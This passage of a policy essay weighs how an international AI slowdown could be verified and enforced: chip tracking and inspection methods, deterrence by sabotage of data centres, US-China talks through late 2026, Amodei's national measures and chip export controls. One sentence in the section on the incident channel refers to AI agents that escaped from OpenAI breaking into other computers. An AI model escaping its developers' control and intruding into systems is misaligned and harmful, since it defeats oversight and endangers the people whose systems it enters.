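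### What inspectors could detect

The supply of AI chips is easy to monitor at its source. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they left. Chips already in use are harder to find, especially in small groups. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a cluster of 50,000 draws as much power as a town, but a hundred could fit into an ordinary office building.

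The table compares the main methods. Some of the times are rough judgements, because nobody has tried most of these methods on AI.

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Data centres above about 10,000 H100s | Days to weeks | Probably misses small sites |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Days, or up to 90 days if only the register reveals it | Doesn't find chips made before the treaty |
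| Inspectors, cameras and power meters on site | Large training runs at declared sites | Hours to days | Useless at sites nobody has declared |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nothing, but they make large training runs impractical | Before the run starts | Better methods for training across scattered chips |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | False reports of what chips did | Days to weeks | Only covers work that the owner has declared |
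| Monitoring built into chips | Forbidden uses of a chip | Almost at once | Probably two to five years from being secure enough |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research and hidden sites | Anywhere from days to many years | Nobody can count on a witness |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors could question staff and examine hardware, an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That seems right for declared data centres, where inspectors could check the results of several methods against each other. For a secret site, inspectors would first need to know where to look, and they might have to wait for a defector, as the West did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

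Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A few people can work on a new training method with ordinary computers, leaving little for satellites to detect. The draft relies on whistleblowers to report violations, and would offer them and their families asylum abroad. Some AI researchers are frightened enough of superintelligence to risk reporting one, which was much less true of Soviet weapons scientists.

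The draft's rules concentrate on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing AI systems were clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. That assumption has become doubtful, since by late 2026 AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues say that once systems are that capable, a treaty must also control how people use them.

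That would make inspections much more intrusive. An agent that answers a customer's questions and one that searches for a better training method can run on the same chips and use similar amounts of power. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see what the agents were doing, which a company or an army would be very reluctant to allow.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also try to prevent a breakout without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start with spying and quiet interference in a rival's training runs.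 If that failed, it could attack the data centre or its power supply.

This has some advantages over inspection. Neither side has to sign anything, let in foreign officials or trust the other. The largest data centres are also easy to find and hard to defend. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals already have the means to do this, and suggest ways to make the threat safer, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

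Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worry that such threats would be unstable. A state would have to guess when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to attack, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. If the chance of one side wrongly deciding to attack were 5% each year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 40%.

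Quiet sabotage is also a poor warning. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so engineers might mistake it for a bug and start again, or blame the wrong country. If a state expects its rival to spread its chips out or move them underground, it has a reason to attack while it still can, and each side would know that the other was thinking this way.

The strikes on Iran are a discouraging example. By American estimates, they delayed its nuclear programme by only about three months, and they ended the inspections. Sabotage might delay AI by more, because data centres take longer than that to rebuild. But China, unlike Iran, could threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation.

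MIRI's draft treaty includes both inspection and sabotage. Inspections would make an attack less likely to be a mistake, and the possibility of an attack would discourage cheating, so the combination seems safer than threats alone. Sabotage as a last resort after a failed inspection would still be dangerous, but both sides would at least have agreed on what counted as a violation.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

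American and Chinese leaders are far from discussing anything like MIRI's draft. In June, Anthropic said a real pause would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

In his September essay, Amodei argued for a global slowdown while also urging the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. The Chinese foreign ministry criticized the essay two days later, as BNN Bloomberg's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported, and called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to WJCT News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The reaction is understandable, since a country that hears both requests together may see the slowdown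 as another way to keep it behind. But nobody had offered China equal limits, so the reaction doesn't show that it would reject them.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, hoped that the two governments would start to create time for safety work at their meeting later that month. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

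None of this limits AI development. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs and reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. According to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026), Trump wanted nothing about AI development to change. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House did announce that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

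The incident channel could still be useful. If agents like those that escaped from OpenAI broke into Chinese computers, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. Scher and colleagues include AI hotlines among the steps governments could take now to prepare for a treaty. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But by then they had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, while the United States and China have barely begun to talk about AI limits.

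The November talks did not bring limits any closer. Trump rejected global regulation. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in military AI decisions, but such a rule would not limit how fast companies improve AI. At home, Trump had already chosen the voluntary White House Accord over binding rules.

Technical cooperation may be easier to arrange. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that working with a rival carries risks, and suggests verification methods and shared safety protocols as suitable areas. American and Chinese engineers could test ways of checking how chips are used before their governments agree on any limit. If leaders later became frightened enough to want a treaty, they would not have to wait several years for the equipment to verify it.

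China could also enforce limits at home more easily than many Americans assume. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and says they have not dramatically slowed innovation. Because the government already registers models, it would have a head start in carrying out a treaty. But compliance by Chinese companies would not reassure Washington about secret work by the state.

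### Amodei's alternative to a halt

In early December Amodei said that the United States should pause AI development only if China did too, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances "very low" but said "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

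He also doubted that a joint halt would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he preferred national regulation, chip export controls, faster adoption of safeguards by AI companies, and limits on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). He thought that in an optimistic scenario these measures could provide one or two extra years for safety work, with a smaller chance of more.

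In the simple model used earlier, one extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 28%, and two years lower it to 20%. That would be a large benefit from measures that need no treaty, but one to two years looks like a high estimate for the measures he lists. The model by Gould and Bostock gives a delay of about four months for a legal waiting period of 60 days, so the other eight to twenty months would have to come from stricter rules at home and from slowing China. Unless American companies also slow down, slowing China mainly increases their lead and does little for safety.

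A package of national measures would do less damage than a treaty if it failed. Congress could repeal the waiting period and keep the export controls, and there would be no inspectors to withdraw. But China would have promised nothing, so it could catch up while the United States held back. Amodei's measures can therefore last only as long as the American lead, whereas a treaty could in principle outlast it.

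### Whether export controls help or hurt

The case for controlling chip exports starts with that lead, which rests partly on America's much larger share of the world's AI chips. If the United States paused and China kept going, China could make up for having fewer chips by finding better methods, but that would take time. At the present rate of improvement, each doubling of China's computing power would save it about eight months. Amodei thinks American companies' whole lead is about that long, so selling China many more chips could use up most of the time available for a careful slowdown.

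Some Americans think the United States already has a large enough lead to act alone. In *America First*, mtslive argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore pace AI progress on its own. If Scher and colleagues are right that the gap is about six months, the United States could do so only briefly. Tighter controls might lengthen the gap, which is why people who want a slowdown and people who want to beat China often support the same policy.

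Controls also give American negotiators something to offer. Under MIRI's draft, members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while countries outside the treaty would normally get none, so China would gain access to chips by accepting inspections. A similar exchange worked for a while with Iran.

The main counterargument is that controls push China to do without American chips. Verification would be much easier if nearly all advanced chips came from a few factories that inspectors could watch. Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging supply chain of its own. Bessent thinks it is many years behind, but each year of controls gives Chinese companies more reason to invest in it. China would control the factories in that supply chain, and some of their chips might never appear in a register.

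A shortage of computing power may also lead researchers to better methods. The Carnegie Endowment calls Chinese researchers "incredibly inventive" even though the controls leave them with far less computing power. They could develop safety techniques that both countries would want to share, but they could also reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs. In the breakout formula, a method that makes training three times as efficient helps a secret project as much as tripling its hidden chips. It is impossible to say how much of this inventiveness comes from the controls, since every AI company has a reason to save computation.

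A treaty that froze both countries at their present share of chips would also be hard for China to accept politically, because it would leave China with about a seventh of America's computing power. Japan's admirals long resented a naval treaty that limited them to 60% of American tonnage. Chinese leaders might accept a one-to-seven ratio if they thought the alternative was losing control to a superintelligence, but not if they thought the United States had invented the danger to stay ahead.

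On balance, the controls probably make a slowdown more feasible while China depends on foreign chips, because they lengthen the American lead and give Washington something valuable to trade. But they would help an agreement only if Washington were willing to offer China access to American chips in return for limits. In November it was tightening the controls and rejecting global regulation, which encouraged China to build its own chips without giving it a reason to accept limits. The longer that continues, the less an offer of American chips will be worth.
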